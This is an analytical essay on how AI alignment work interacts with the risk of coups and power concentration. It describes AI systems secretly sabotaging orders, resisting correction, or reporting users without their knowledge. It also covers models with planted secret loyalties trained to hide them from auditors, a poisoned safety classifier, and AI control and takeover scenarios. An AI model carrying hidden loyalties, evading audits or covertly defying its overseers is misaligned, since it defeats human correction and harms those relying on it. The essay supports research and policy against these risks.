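Another distinction is between static alignment, in which an AI's goals match its controllers' goals now, and dynamic alignment, in which they keep matching as the controllers change their minds. Suppose a defence minister wants an AI to protect the country's borders, and a year later decides to arrest the opposition. A statically aligned AI would keep protecting the borders, while a dynamically aligned one would help with the arrests. But if the minister had described the original task badly and later tried to correct it, the statically aligned AI would ignore the correction too, and so would be misaligned.

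#### Findings by technique

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think several influential techniques probably do make catastrophic abuse easier in practice. The most common is training on feedback. People, or another model applying written principles, compare possible answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers use this to make models helpful and honest and to make them refuse dangerous requests, but it works for any preferences the trainer supplies. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", the 2022 paper that introduced the version with written principles, acknowledged that it could also make it easier to train "pernicious systems". A developer can also train the refusals away, so they restrain its customers much more than they restrain the developer.

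In representation engineering, researchers identify the activity inside a model that goes with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken that activity while the model is running. This requires access to the model's internals, so only the developer of a closed model can use the technique on it. That keeps the technique from ordinary criminals, but developers are the people best placed to seize power with AI.

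The conflict is clearest for corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it, retrain it or switch it off. Developers want this in case they have given a model the wrong goals. But whoever holds the controls can also use them to give the model worse goals. *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* calls this the "dictator problem". A feudal king needed the support of his lords, and each generation of technology has reduced the number of supporters a ruler needs. If AI that always deferred to its controller replaced soldiers and officials, a ruler could need very few.

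The conflict is weaker for robustness, a model's ability to keep behaving as intended when given unusual inputs, including attempts to trick it. A robust model is harder for a criminal to misuse, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no comparably direct way for this research to help someone seize power. But a perfectly robust model with bad goals would be hard to redirect.

They are also hopeful about AI control, which tries to stop a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. A developer might limit the model's permissions or have another system check its actions. Control does less than feedback training to make the model obedient. It could even help against a human conspiracy if outsiders can see the records of the model's use, because these would include what the company's leaders had asked it to do. If only the leaders can see the records, they can use them to detect disobedience.

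A model that pursues its own goals over long periods is more dangerous than a passive tool if those goals are wrong. But it could also refuse to help a dictator, which a passive tool can't do.

#### How much the conflict matters

Kinds of safety research therefore differ greatly in how much they could help a would-be dictator. Research could add to the danger by giving people finer control over AI than they need to prevent an AI takeover, or by removing the deterrent of an AI that might turn on its owner. Experiments that demonstrate misalignment do neither, and they might make a plotter more cautious. Control research could in principle encourage a plotter, but many developers would probably continue developing AI without it.

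If nobody solves alignment and AI takes over, people will have no more say in the future than they would under a dictator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment techniques may be worth using even if they make abuse more likely, depending on how much the techniques change the risks of takeover and abuse. Nobody has measured these effects. The two researchers base their findings on what each technique would let people do, and they call the matter "necessarily speculative".

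One proposal is for more research on preventing a takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control of AI behaviour. Another is for alignment papers to include a short assessment of how malicious people could use the technique. This would take little work, though researchers may underestimate how easily their own techniques could be misused.

### How AI could help someone seize power

Coup leaders have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate with them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could remove this need in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025):

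- Open loyalty: a head of state could order military AI systems that obey the head of state and not the law.
- Secret loyalty: someone could train AI systems to serve them while appearing to work normally for everybody else. If those systems helped to build later ones, they could pass the loyalty on.
- Exclusive access: a small group could keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan, persuade people or break into other computers.

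In the first case, the AI is perfectly aligned with its commander, so ordinary alignment research would not help. An AI with a secret loyalty is aligned with the plotter but misaligned with everyone else who relies on it. Exclusive access does not require the AI to have unusual goals.

The plotters might not need a large force. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes staged a successful coup by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. But armed forces would first have to hand much of their work to AI, and they have good reasons to be careful.

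Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers put rules against helping with coups in their model specifications and government contracts. They also want developers to audit models for secret loyalties, protect the training process from insiders and share strong capabilities with several independent groups. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup. None of these steps reduces the number of developers, and governments can buy from several suppliers only if several exist.

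Preventing coups might also prevent an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that a person who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned system to seize power. The plotter would have to trust AI with the attempt and could not easily have people monitor the AI. No such coup has ever happened, so this is only an argument, but it gives people who worry mainly about misalignment a reason to care about coups.

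### Audits for hidden goals

A model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately made it serve a particular person or organisation without telling its operators, users or auditors. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes this from misalignment that emerges by accident. A narrow loyalty might appear only after a password and lead to one fixed action. A model with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities to help that person or organisation in everything it did, and decide for itself how to do so. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by the same authors, early experiments show that narrow loyalties are feasible, but it is not yet known whether current methods can produce broad ones.

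The summary cites a mild case from July 2025, when people found that xAI's Grok 4 was checking the stated views of Elon Musk, the company's founder, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from information the model had about its own origins. If so, nobody had deliberately made Grok loyal to Musk, but the effect on users was much the same as if someone had.

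An auditor can look for a hidden goal without knowing how it got there. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists foreign states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI agents among those who might tamper with a model, and Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* also includes misaligned AI. Tampering by AI is a real possibility because AI now helps to build its own successors. The defences are largely the same for all these attackers: protect the computers used for training, check the training data, examine the finished model and monitor it in use. For example, a log that nobody can alter will record an unauthorised change whether an executive or an AI agent made it.

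#### What auditors can find

Auditors are not yet very good at examining finished models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested them on versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

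An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. When it could only chat with the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having another model write many varied openings, without the usual chat format, for the suspect model to continue. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did not do as well.

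Results varied widely around the average. With the best tool, the investigator identified more than 80 per cent of the behaviours that came from documents. The tool helped much less when the behaviour came from example conversations, and hardly at all if the model had also received the stronger training against confession.

A success rate of 58 per cent is too low to rely on for military AI, and allowing ten guesses made the test easier. Every model also had something to find, so the experiment doesn't show how often an investigator would wrongly flag a model with nothing to find. In other ways the test was too hard, because Haiku 4.5 was a fairly small model working to a strict limit. A real audit could use a better investigator and take much longer.

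Several audits would be better than one, but auditors with similar tools would probably all fail on the same models, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that success depended heavily on how they had trained the model. If three auditors each had a 58 per cent chance of finding a hidden goal and their mistakes were unrelated, at least one would find it 1 − 0.42<sup>3</sup>, or about 93 per cent, of the time. Shared failures would lower that figure.

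*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained narrow loyalties into Qwen 2.5 models. With realistic levels of access, auditors who could only question the models could not tell them apart from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never revealed a loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for.

#### Who conducts the audit

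A secret loyalty has a beneficiary, so auditors can start by testing how a model treats likely beneficiaries. For example, they could ask it for advice on two lawsuits that differ only in whether the defendant is the developer's chief executive or a stranger, and compare the answers. An accidental goal might be almost anything, so it is less obvious what to test for.

But a person who plants a secret loyalty may know how the audit works, or even be in charge of it. An internal audit can be a good defence against misalignment if the company wants to find problems, but it offers little protection against the company's own leaders. Insiders can also corrupt the monitoring. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites research in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a safety classifier. It recommends that developers restrict access to the training process,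 even for executives, and that governments get their testing tools from someone other than the company they are testing.

Audits therefore help with both risks, but they need to be independent to do much about concentrated power. They may also deter people better than they deter AI, because nobody chooses a goal that appears by accident in training. An executive who thinks there is a one-in-two chance of being caught and going to prison might decide not to give a model a goal deliberately.

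### AI that refuses to help

In 1991, the leaders of a Soviet coup ordered the Alpha Group, an elite force, to storm the Russian parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was sheltering. The group's commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* gives this as an example of a decision that AI systems might one day make in place of people.

A Lawfare essay on "AI henchmen" imagines an elite military unit of AI agents, which might carry out an order that no human soldier would. In the essay's less dramatic example, AI agents at the tax authority could choose a president's opponents for audits without leaving any record of a conscious decision to discriminate.

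*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers design agents to obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical review of the proposal, explains that such agents would refuse to break the law even when doing so would benefit the people they work for. The proposal draws on existing law, which holds employees responsible for crimes they commit on orders. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* adds that an AI that merely follows its user's intentions does not fear prison or disgrace, so developers have to build in a reason to obey the law.

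Making AI agents follow the law would also help against misalignment, if it worked. The July attack on Hugging Face involved breaking into another company's computers, which is normally a crime when a person does it. Agents with a firm commitment to the law would not have taken part. But developers would have to instil that commitment with the same imperfect methods they use for everything else, and a misaligned model might obey the law only until it could safely stop. Alignment research would therefore still be needed, with law-following as an additional goal.

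The law also leaves gaps. Forethought describes a general who tells a law-following AI to build a regiment of AI systems that are loyal to him alone and able to break the law. If no rule forbids the AI from creating such systems, it may comply. A ruler with a compliant legislature could change the law. During a constitutional crisis, the courts and the president might disagree about what the law requires. Developers may therefore need to give their AI systems a separate rule against helping anyone seize power, and it would have to cover building other AI systems that might help.

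#### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, a 79-page statement of the values and behaviour it wants from the model, instructs Claude to refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic makes the request. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) calls the document the most sophisticated of its kind, but doubts that it can do what people might hope.

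Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models. The company told *Time* that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution, although a refusal could matter most in military use. In the February dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, Anthropic relied on its contract. According to Abiri, the government then banned Claude but kept using it during the strikes on Iran because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove. The contract's limits formally remained, but neither the company nor the ban could quickly change what the armed forces were using.

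Abiri also objects that Anthropic chose the values itself and put its own instructions above those of its customers. A second essay in Lawfare points out that a constitution usually limits a ruler's power, but this one is addressed mainly to Claude. These are fair criticisms. Anthropic can remove a refusal it has written into a model, so the rule protects the public from Anthropic only if someone outside the company can check that it is still there.

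Some evidence suggests that a wider group could choose a model's values. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI model. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's principles performed as well on language and reasoning tasks as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less bias in nine areas. This is far from aligning AI with everyone, but it suggests that a company can align a model with a group broader than its own staff without making the model worse.

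#### Refusal and correction

An AI that resists a dictator could also resist people trying to fix it. The danger is much smaller if it behaves like a conscientious objector, refusing to take part but letting people retrain it or switch it off. An AI that secretly sabotages orders it considers unjust would be much harder to distinguish from a misaligned one.

Because of this restraint, a dictator can retrain an AI that objects. But retraining takes time and the help of engineers, who might object or tell someone. A refusal would then do more to warn people than to stop the dictator, and its value would depend on whether anyone could respond.

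Competition could gradually weaken such rules. In another of Forethought's examples, a conscientious AI sabotages a military operation, and the president replaces it with a competitor's model that follows instructions. Forethought replies that constitutional crises are rare, so ordinary customers won't choose a model by how it behaves in one, and refusing to help with a coup costs the developer almost no business. This is convincing for ordinary customers, but a government planning to abuse its power would care a great deal, and it might be the developer's largest customer. Forethought suggests agreeing on clear rules with both political parties beforehand, which would make it harder for a president to portray a refusal as disloyalty.

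According to the same essay, an AI's character could make a takeover less likely. A developer might aim for several separate traits, such as honesty, deference to people and a lack of interest in the distant future, so that failing to instil one would not be disastrous. But training that fails for one trait may well fail for the others.

### Transparency, whistleblowers and outside evaluators

A developer can publish what its models can do, the specification it trains them to follow and how it uses them internally. Outsiders can then look for signs of misalignment by comparing a model's behaviour with its specification, and check whether the specification favours the developer or a politician. Public pressure may correct such an open bias. Transparency would not reveal a secret loyalty, because the published specification would leave it out, so audits are also needed.

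Protecting whistleblowers helps with both risks because the same employees might notice a faked safety test or a plan to misuse a model. But this will become less useful as AI replaces employees, and a conspiracy that relied almost entirely on AI might have no human witnesses.

AI systems could act as witnesses themselves. Forethought gives the hypothetical example of an AI that manages deliveries, notices a member of a doomsday cult ordering DNA samples and laboratory equipment, and contacts the authorities. Such reports would be very useful when correct, but an AI that was mistaken or had been tricked could report many innocent people. It would also be acting without its user's knowledge, which developers generally want to discourage. A safer rule might let an AI report only certain serious dangers, and only to an office that its operators knew about in advance.

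Outside evaluators can do more than whistleblowers because they don't have to wait for someone to come forward. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung count compulsory risk assessments by outsiders as "uniform improvements", which reduce at least one risk without increasing the other. Their other examples include legal liability for harm and customer identity checks. They think measures like these involve a conflict much less often than technical alignment research does.

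Identity checks are probably not a uniform improvement, because they let developers decide who gets full access. An assessment can also turn into a licence if the assessor can block a model. The case for a uniform improvement is strongest for evaluators who can inspect and publish but can't give orders, though they also can't stop a dangerous model themselves.

Evaluators would need to ask different questions about the two risks. METR investigated what OpenAI's agents had done in the July attack and why. Evaluators investigating a possible coup would have to look at the company's leaders: who had access to the strongest models, what they asked for and whether anyone had removed the usual restrictions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend that safety tests routinely consider abuse by a model's designers as well as its users. Evaluators would also have to be independent enough to report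 what they found, and Karpf doubts they would be if they hoped to work for the company later.

### Remedies for concentrated power that backfire

Measures against concentrated power can make other dangers worse. The most obvious remedy is to have more frontier developers so that none gets too far ahead, but the race argument counts against it. Helping a second or third developer keep up would do a lot to prevent a monopoly, while adding a tenth would do much less and bring most of the same dangers.

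Wider access to existing models avoids some of this, because nobody has to train a new one. The main drawback is misuse. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing strong capabilities widely when this is safe and otherwise giving them to several trusted groups, such as Congress and auditors. The legislature could then check what the executive was doing without the same tools being available to criminals. Publishing the weights, or making a leading developer sell them to its rivals, spreads power further but is much harder to reverse.

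80,000 Hours also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that no single government could control all the computing power. This would make it harder for an American president to cut off other countries. But it would give thieves more places to steal model weights from, and a country that wanted to slow AI down would need the agreement of more governments.

Research on detecting secret loyalties could help someone create them, because scientists have to build models with secret loyalties in order to study them. One researcher who worked on *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* suggested publishing studies of such models without explaining how to make them. That is sensible, although it would make the results harder for other scientists to check. 80,000 Hours worries that publicity about coups could inspire ambitious people to attempt one, or start a race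 in which each group tries to seize power before another does. It therefore prefers work on audits and transparency to detailed descriptions of how a coup might succeed.

#### State oversight of companies

Government oversight is the hardest case because it can move the danger from one group to another. Suppose a company's chief executive wants to train a secret loyalty into models that the government will use. An agency with its own experts, access to the training records and the power to demand changes would have a good chance of stopping this. The agency would also check for misalignment, so it would seem to reduce both risks.

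Suppose a president then takes control of the agency. Its experts know how each company's models respond to illegal orders, and it can demand changes, so the president could force a company to remove its models' refusals. The demand might not have to be public, because the agency already handles confidential information.

In the February dispute, an agency with the authority to override Anthropic's contract could have directly removed the contract's limits on military use. Letting elected officials rather than a company decide how the armed forces use AI is reasonable for ordinary policy, but it offers no protection if those officials break the law.

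Dividing the authority would help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want the legislature to have its own technical experts so that it doesn't rely on what the executive tells it. Separate bodies could inspect models and order changes, and courts could review any order. If an AI system were escaping human control, however, several bodies that had to agree might respond too late. A narrow emergency power to switch a system off would deal with much of this problem, and would be less useful to a plotter than a power to retrain it.

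### Likely effects compared

The table gives rough judgements, not measured effects. Each compares a reasonably well-designed version of the measure with doing nothing.

| Measure | Likely effect on misalignment risk | Likely effect on concentrated power | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on feedback | Lowers it | May raise it | Who chooses the preferences |
| Corrigibility | Lowers it | Raises it if one group has the controls | How many people must approve a change |
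| Robustness | Mostly lowers it | Little effect | Whether the goals were right to begin with |
| AI control | Lowers it | Little effect, or lowers it | Whether outsiders can see the records |
| Demonstrations of misalignment | Lower it | Little effect | Whether developers respond |
| Audits for hidden goals | Lower it | Lower it | Independence from the developer and better tools |
| Security of the training process | Lowers it | Lowers it | Whether it applies to executives |
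| AI that obeys the law or refuses to help seize power | Lowers it slightly, unless the AI resists correction | Lowers it | Whether military models have the same rules |
| Transparency and whistleblower protection | Lower it | Lower it | Whether anyone acts on the information |
| Outside evaluators | Lower it | Lower it if they report publicly | Who pays them and whether they can give orders |
| Access for legislators and auditors | Little effect, or lowers it | Lowers it | Security of the shared models |
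| Access for everyone | Uncertain, and raises misuse risk | Lowers it | How dangerous the capabilities are |
| More frontier developers | Raises it | Lowers it | How careful the additional developers are |
| Oversight by the executive alone | Lowers it | Lowers it for companies and raises it for officials | Courts and an informed legislature |

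## Whether the two risks can be prioritised separately

Some measures lower one risk and raise the other. Choosing among them means deciding how much concentrated power to accept in return for a smaller chance of AI takeover. Many people would rather avoid that comparison by having one group work on misalignment and another on concentrated power, each choosing whatever works best for its own problem. Whether this division of labour is sensible depends on what the two groups keep separate.

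### Research, funding, rankings and measures

Researching the two risks separately causes little trouble. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher at EuroSafeAI, assumes for the sake of argument that AI does what its operators want. It then traces how AI could concentrate ideological, economic, military and political power, the four kinds that the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished. The assumption isn't true yet, but it lets the researcher study one problem at a time. Misalignment researchers simplify in a similar way when they set aside who owns a model and test whether it deceives people.

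The simplifying assumption that alignment is solved has to be dropped when a finding becomes a recommendation. One of the researcher's tentative ideas is to build models with different allegiances so that they check each other. This could make a coup harder if every model served its own side faithfully. But if alignment is unsolved, it would fill a government with AI systems that have conflicting goals and might not follow anyone's orders.

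Funders can specialise too. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, offered grants typically starting at between $100,000 and $2 million a year. Longview wanted work specifically on power concentration, not "adjacent issues like AI safety". But it also told applicants to consider whether their projects could worsen other extreme risks, including the risk from power-seeking AI. It warned, for example, that tools for detecting tampering with a model could help a state control how companies train their models.

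Some projects belong to both subjects. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Mitigate AI-driven power concentration* programme, the Center for AI Safety is to invite research on safeguards that people can't easily remove from open-weight models. If that research succeeds, developers could spread power by publishing more models, with less danger of misuse.

People can also rank the two risks separately. 80,000 Hours puts AI takeover at the top of its list of problems and AI-enabled power concentration among the most pressing of the rest. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson calls coups comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. An extra person may do more good on the less important problem if fewer people work on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that power concentration matters a tenth as much as AI takeover, and that 50 people work on it while 1,000 work on takeover. If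 the value of one more person's work is the problem's importance divided by the number of people already working on it, a newcomer does twice as much good on power concentration (0.1 ÷ 50 against 1 ÷ 1,000). Davidson similarly argues that the case for working on coups would be strong even if a human takeover were a tenth as bad as an AI takeover.

Researchers, funders and people planning careers can go on specialising in one risk even if all four premises of the entanglement argument are true. The argument is a direct objection only to choosing a law, a treaty or an institution by its effect on one risk, because one such measure can change both.

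### A simple model of the choice

Let *m* be the chance of AI takeover, and let *p* be the chance of extreme power concentration if no AI takeover occurs. The chance that one or the other happens is then

*m* + (1 − *m*)*p*

The factor 1 − *m* is there because people can hold lasting power only if AI has not taken it from them. If a misaligned AI later overthrows a dictator, that counts as an AI takeover.

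The total can also be written as 1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*), which makes it easier to see when the two risks can safely be handled separately. If every measure changed only *m* or only *p*, one team could minimise *m* and another could minimise *p*, and together they would reach the lowest total without coordinating. This property, called separability, can fail when a single measure changes both numbers.

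Suppose a government is choosing among four arrangements. In an open release, developers publish the weights of their strongest models. A single project has binding checks if outsiders can inspect and stop it. All the figures are invented to illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates.

| Arrangement | *m* | *p* | Total risk | Total if every *m* is three times as high | Total if every *p* is three times as high |
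|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked single project | 7.5% | 10% | 16.75% | 30.25% | 35.25% |
| Several regulated developers | 10% | 5% | 14.5% | 33.5% | 23.5% |
| Open release | 14% | 3% | 16.58% | 43.74% | 21.74% |
| Single project with binding checks | 8% | 6% | 13.52% | 28.56% | 24.56% |

On the original figures, planners who look only at AI takeover choose the unchecked single project, and planners who look only at concentrated power choose open release. These are the two worst arrangements overall. Neither group would pick the best one, the single project with binding checks. Planners who care only about takeover even have a reason to oppose the checks, because the checks raise *m* from 7.5 to 8 per cent. Checks could have this effect if, for instance, more people had to agree before the project could respond to a dangerous model.

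The checked project is best only if its checks hold. If they fail, the government has an unchecked single project. Let *q* be the probability that they hold. The checked project then beats several regulated developers if

13.52*q* + 16.75(1 − *q*) < 14.5

which requires *q* to be above about 70 per cent. This is a demanding standard, because the checks have to last for as long as the project could abuse its power. Over five years, they would need to survive each year with a probability of about 93 per cent. Hadshar and Davidson's doubts about rules that a sole developer can go back on, set out in their Forethought paper, apply here too. Someone who shares those doubts should prefer several regulated developers, even though the checked project looks better on paper.

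These figures also assume that a single project makes AI takeover less likely, and 80,000 Hours is not sure that it does. It says concentrated power could reduce several dangers, including AI takeover, war between great powers and the misuse of biological weapons. But it weighs these benefits against the dangers of the struggle for power, and thinks it is unclear whether the net effect on other AI risks would be helpful or harmful. If the unchecked project's *m* were 11 per cent instead of 7.5 per cent, its total would be 19.9 per cent, and it would be worse than several regulated developers for both risks. Even planners who cared only about misalignment would then reject it.

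### If AI takeover is much more likely

Ignoring the risk of a human dictatorship would do less harm if AI takeover were much likelier, and some people think takeover is so much likelier that planners can safely ignore dictatorship. If every *m* in the table is three times as high, the unchecked single project has a lower total risk than several regulated developers (30.25 against 33.5 per cent). Planners who consider only takeover still miss the best arrangement, the checked project, but their mistake adds about 1.7 percentage points of risk instead of 3.2. Similarly, if every *p* is three times as high, planners who consider only concentrated power choose open release, which is then the best of the four arrangements.

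When one risk dominates, treating the two separately therefore does less harm if planners focus on the dominant risk, but far more if they focus on the other. If every *m* were tripled, planners who considered only concentrated power would still choose open release, leaving them about 15 points worse off than with the checked project.

It is hard to be confident about which of these situations is real. On the invented figures, several regulated developers do better than the unchecked single project until every *m* is multiplied by about 1.8. Carlsmith's estimate of the risk of AI takeover rose by a larger factor between 2021 and 2022. A planner whose best estimate could double within a year or two should be reluctant to choose an institution that makes sense only if that estimate is right, especially if the institution would be hard to abolish.

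People who are sure that takeover is the greater danger can still use the joint calculation by entering a higher value of *m*. With either the original *m* or triple that value, the calculation favours adding checks to a single project if the checks will hold. They would not learn this if they ignored *p*.

### Is rule by a few people as bad as an AI takeover?

Adding the two probabilities treats the outcomes as equally bad. To allow for a difference, multiply the second term by *s*, the badness of extreme power concentration compared with AI takeover:

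*m* + (1 − *m*)*ps*

On the original figures, the unchecked single project does the least harm if *s* is below about 0.13, the checked project if *s* is between about 0.13 and about 2, and open release if *s* is higher. People who agree on every probability could therefore still disagree about what to do, because they have different views about how rulers would behave.

Davidson thinks *s* might be more than 1. In *AI-enabled coups*, he mentions having argued that one person taking over the world might be even worse than AI taking over. A misaligned AI might be indifferent to people, whereas a cruel ruler could want them to suffer.

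Seth Herd puts the figure much lower in a 2026 post, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*. ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Herd predicts a 90 to 99 per cent chance of a good or very good outcome if one person controlled ASI and could keep that power for as long as they wanted.

Herd believes that most people wish others more good than harm, and that past rulers caused suffering mainly because they feared losing power, wanted more wealth or had bad information. In one of his examples, a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and the region slaughtered so many animals to meet the target that it crippled production in later years. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence, he argues, would be safe, enormously rich and well advised, so these causes would disappear. Generosity would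 cost the ruler almost nothing, and the ruler would probably become a better person over decades or centuries of secure reflection.

The historical evidence for this is thin, as Herd largely acknowledges. He says his knowledge of Russian serfdom, one of his main examples, comes entirely from asking AI models. A reader replied that Herd had shown only that powerful people hurt others for small gains, which is not very reassuring. Herd answered that such gains would not matter to someone with unlimited wealth, and that most people, including the powerful, have more empathy than sadism.

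Unlimited wealth would remove some motives for cruelty but not all. A ruler might still want adulation, or want everyone to follow a particular religion. Someone who doesn't need other people's labour has less reason to exploit them, but also less reason to keep them alive if they are in the way. The ruler Herd describes would be well informed only if they chose to be, and Herd concedes that leaders tend to collect flatterers and might order an AI to flatter them too.

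80,000 Hours adds that even a kind ruler could make a permanent mistake. It asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as fixed policy. Herd replies, in effect, that a secure ruler would keep learning, since committing to one set of values means giving up the freedom to change them. Neither side has much evidence. But people who disagree with a policy can at least try something else when power is spread out, while under a single ruler they have to wait for that person to reconsider.

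Even Herd's estimates don't settle the value of *s*, because it is an average that depends heavily on how much harm the few worst rulers would do. He gives a 1 to 10 per cent chance that the people most likely to control such AI would include a horrible one who caused suffering on an enormous scale. If that were exactly as bad as an AI takeover and every other ruler did no harm, *s* would be between 0.01 and 0.1, and the unchecked single project would be best. But if 5 per cent of rulers were horrible and each did 20 times as much harm as an AI takeover, *s* would be 1 even if the other 95 per cent did no harm.

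Wrongly adding binding checks to a single project would also do less harm than wrongly leaving them out. The checks increase expected harm by only about 0.1 of a percentage point if *s* is 0.1, but reduce it by more than 3 points if *s* is 1. On these figures, someone who found Herd fairly persuasive would still have good reason to want the checks.

His argument applies more to open release than to several regulated developers. He mainly compares a single ruler with a world where many people have AI that can invent weapons and build still better AI. He thinks preventing disaster in that world would take surveillance so thorough that it would concentrate power anyway. He also expects a few rivals with their own superintelligent systems to be more dangerous than one ruler, because competition and fear would push them into drastic action. But he doesn't examine the case of a few companies that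 a government can still restrain. He would prefer a slowdown or pause to any of these futures. He also thinks that spreading near-future open models, which could not yet threaten humanity's existence, probably makes the world safer.

#### Could a human takeover prevent an AI takeover?

Davidson's argument from neglect can fail if a human takeover would be much less bad than an AI takeover. Suppose a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value, an AI takeover would destroy all of it, and a human takeover would always prevent an AI takeover. If the chance of an AI takeover is otherwise 15 per cent, stopping a human coup loses 15 per cent of the future's value on average, while letting it succeed loses 10 per cent. Work on preventing coups would then be harmful, however few people were doing it.

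The argument is weakest where it assumes that a human takeover reliably prevents an AI takeover. A coup in one country would not stop developers elsewhere from racing. The plotters might train their AI to hide its loyalties from auditors, which would also make any misalignment harder to find. A misaligned AI could even try to increase its own influence by encouraging several ambitious people to seize power.

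A successful coup would also be some evidence that alignment had succeeded. If an AI helped someone seize a country and then handed over control, it was probably doing what its user wanted, and so was less likely to take over itself. Coups would therefore happen mostly in worlds where the risk of AI takeover was already low, and preventing them would give up less protection against AI takeover than the simple calculation implies. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a patient AI might leave a human figurehead in place for years, but it makes human takeovers unlikely to be a useful defence against misaligned AI.

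### If power will concentrate anyway

If power will become extremely concentrated whatever governments do, the choice of measures can make little difference to that risk, and planners might as well focus on misalignment.

There are serious reasons to expect strong pressure in that direction. The EuroSafeAI researcher argues that automation moves economic power from workers to the owners of capital even if many developers compete, because a small minority owns most of the capital. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar described how democracy could become hollow without a coup. Elections would continue, but political parties would choose candidates with the help of AI systems that favoured the companies running them. Most people would live on state handouts and vote for whoever offered the most generous ones. A small group would decide foreign policy, investment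 and what information people saw.

Almost everyone would lose influence in such a world, so they would have good reason to prevent it. Hadshar thinks they might fail because AI could move faster than institutions, and because a permanent shift in power could be hard to distinguish from ordinary corruption. Wars and unemployment would also compete for people's attention, and big investment returns could make many of the current elite less inclined to resist.

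But the choice of measures can still matter when concentration is likely. Suppose that with several regulated developers *p* is 40 per cent and *m* is 10 per cent, for a total risk of 46 per cent. An unchecked single project with an *m* of 7.5 per cent would have a lower total only if its *p* were below about 41.6 per cent. The objection therefore holds only if centralising AI development adds very little to an already high risk of concentration, and an unchecked project could easily add more than 1.6 percentage points.

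The degree of concentration also matters. In the worst scenarios Hadshar describes in the interview, a handful of people make the political decisions that count. In milder ones, a fairly broad set of organisations holds power and elections matter much less than they do now. The milder outcome would be bad, but those organisations could still restrain one another to some extent. A measure that led to the milder outcome instead of the worst one would be valuable even if nothing could preserve democracy in its present form.

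80,000 Hours thinks both the pessimists and the optimists could be wrong. AI capabilities might level off, or automated research might produce only a small acceleration, in which case no developer would get far ahead. Voters, journalists and people already in power would also resist losing influence. But if one developer had exclusive access to overwhelmingly powerful AI, it might be too late for anyone else to do much about it. If that is the danger, planners need to consider the concentration of power before they choose which developers can continue.

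### Design and the number of projects

Hadshar and Davidson think good design matters more than the number of projects, which could make the comparison seem misguided. Perhaps planners should stop arguing about centralisation and build a good version of whatever arrangement they get. The invented figures give this view some support. Adding working checks to a single project lowers the total risk by 3.23 percentage points, while replacing it with several regulated developers lowers it by 2.25.

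But a planner has to consider both risks to judge a design. The checks are a good idea because they cut *p* by four points and raise *m* by only half a point, but someone who measured only *m* would see just the increase. If design matters more than the number of projects, planners who treat the risks separately will make their worst mistakes in the details of the design.

Hadshar has since described an alternative to both a single developer and an unregulated market. She is sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI and worries about international bodies that would put all development in one institution. According to Qureshi, she and MacAskill are more enthusiastic about an international body that hires several competing frontier developers. The developers would have the expertise to notice one another's misconduct, and the body could hold them all to the same safety rules. They might still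 race to win the next contract, so the body would have to reward them for more than speed. This arrangement would probably have a higher *m* than a perfectly careful single project, but its safeguards against abuse would not all depend on one institution continuing to behave well.

Hadshar also warns that a narrow measure against concentrated power can move that power from one group to another. Suppose *p* is 5 per cent, made up of a 3 per cent chance that company leaders seize power and a 2 per cent chance that government officials do. The executive branch then takes charge of auditing models for secret loyalties, which cuts the companies' chance to 1 per cent but raises the officials' chance to 4 per cent. The total is still 5 per cent, but anyone who counted only the danger from companies would think it had fallen by two percentage points. Treating risks separately can therefore fail even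 among people who all want to prevent concentrated power.

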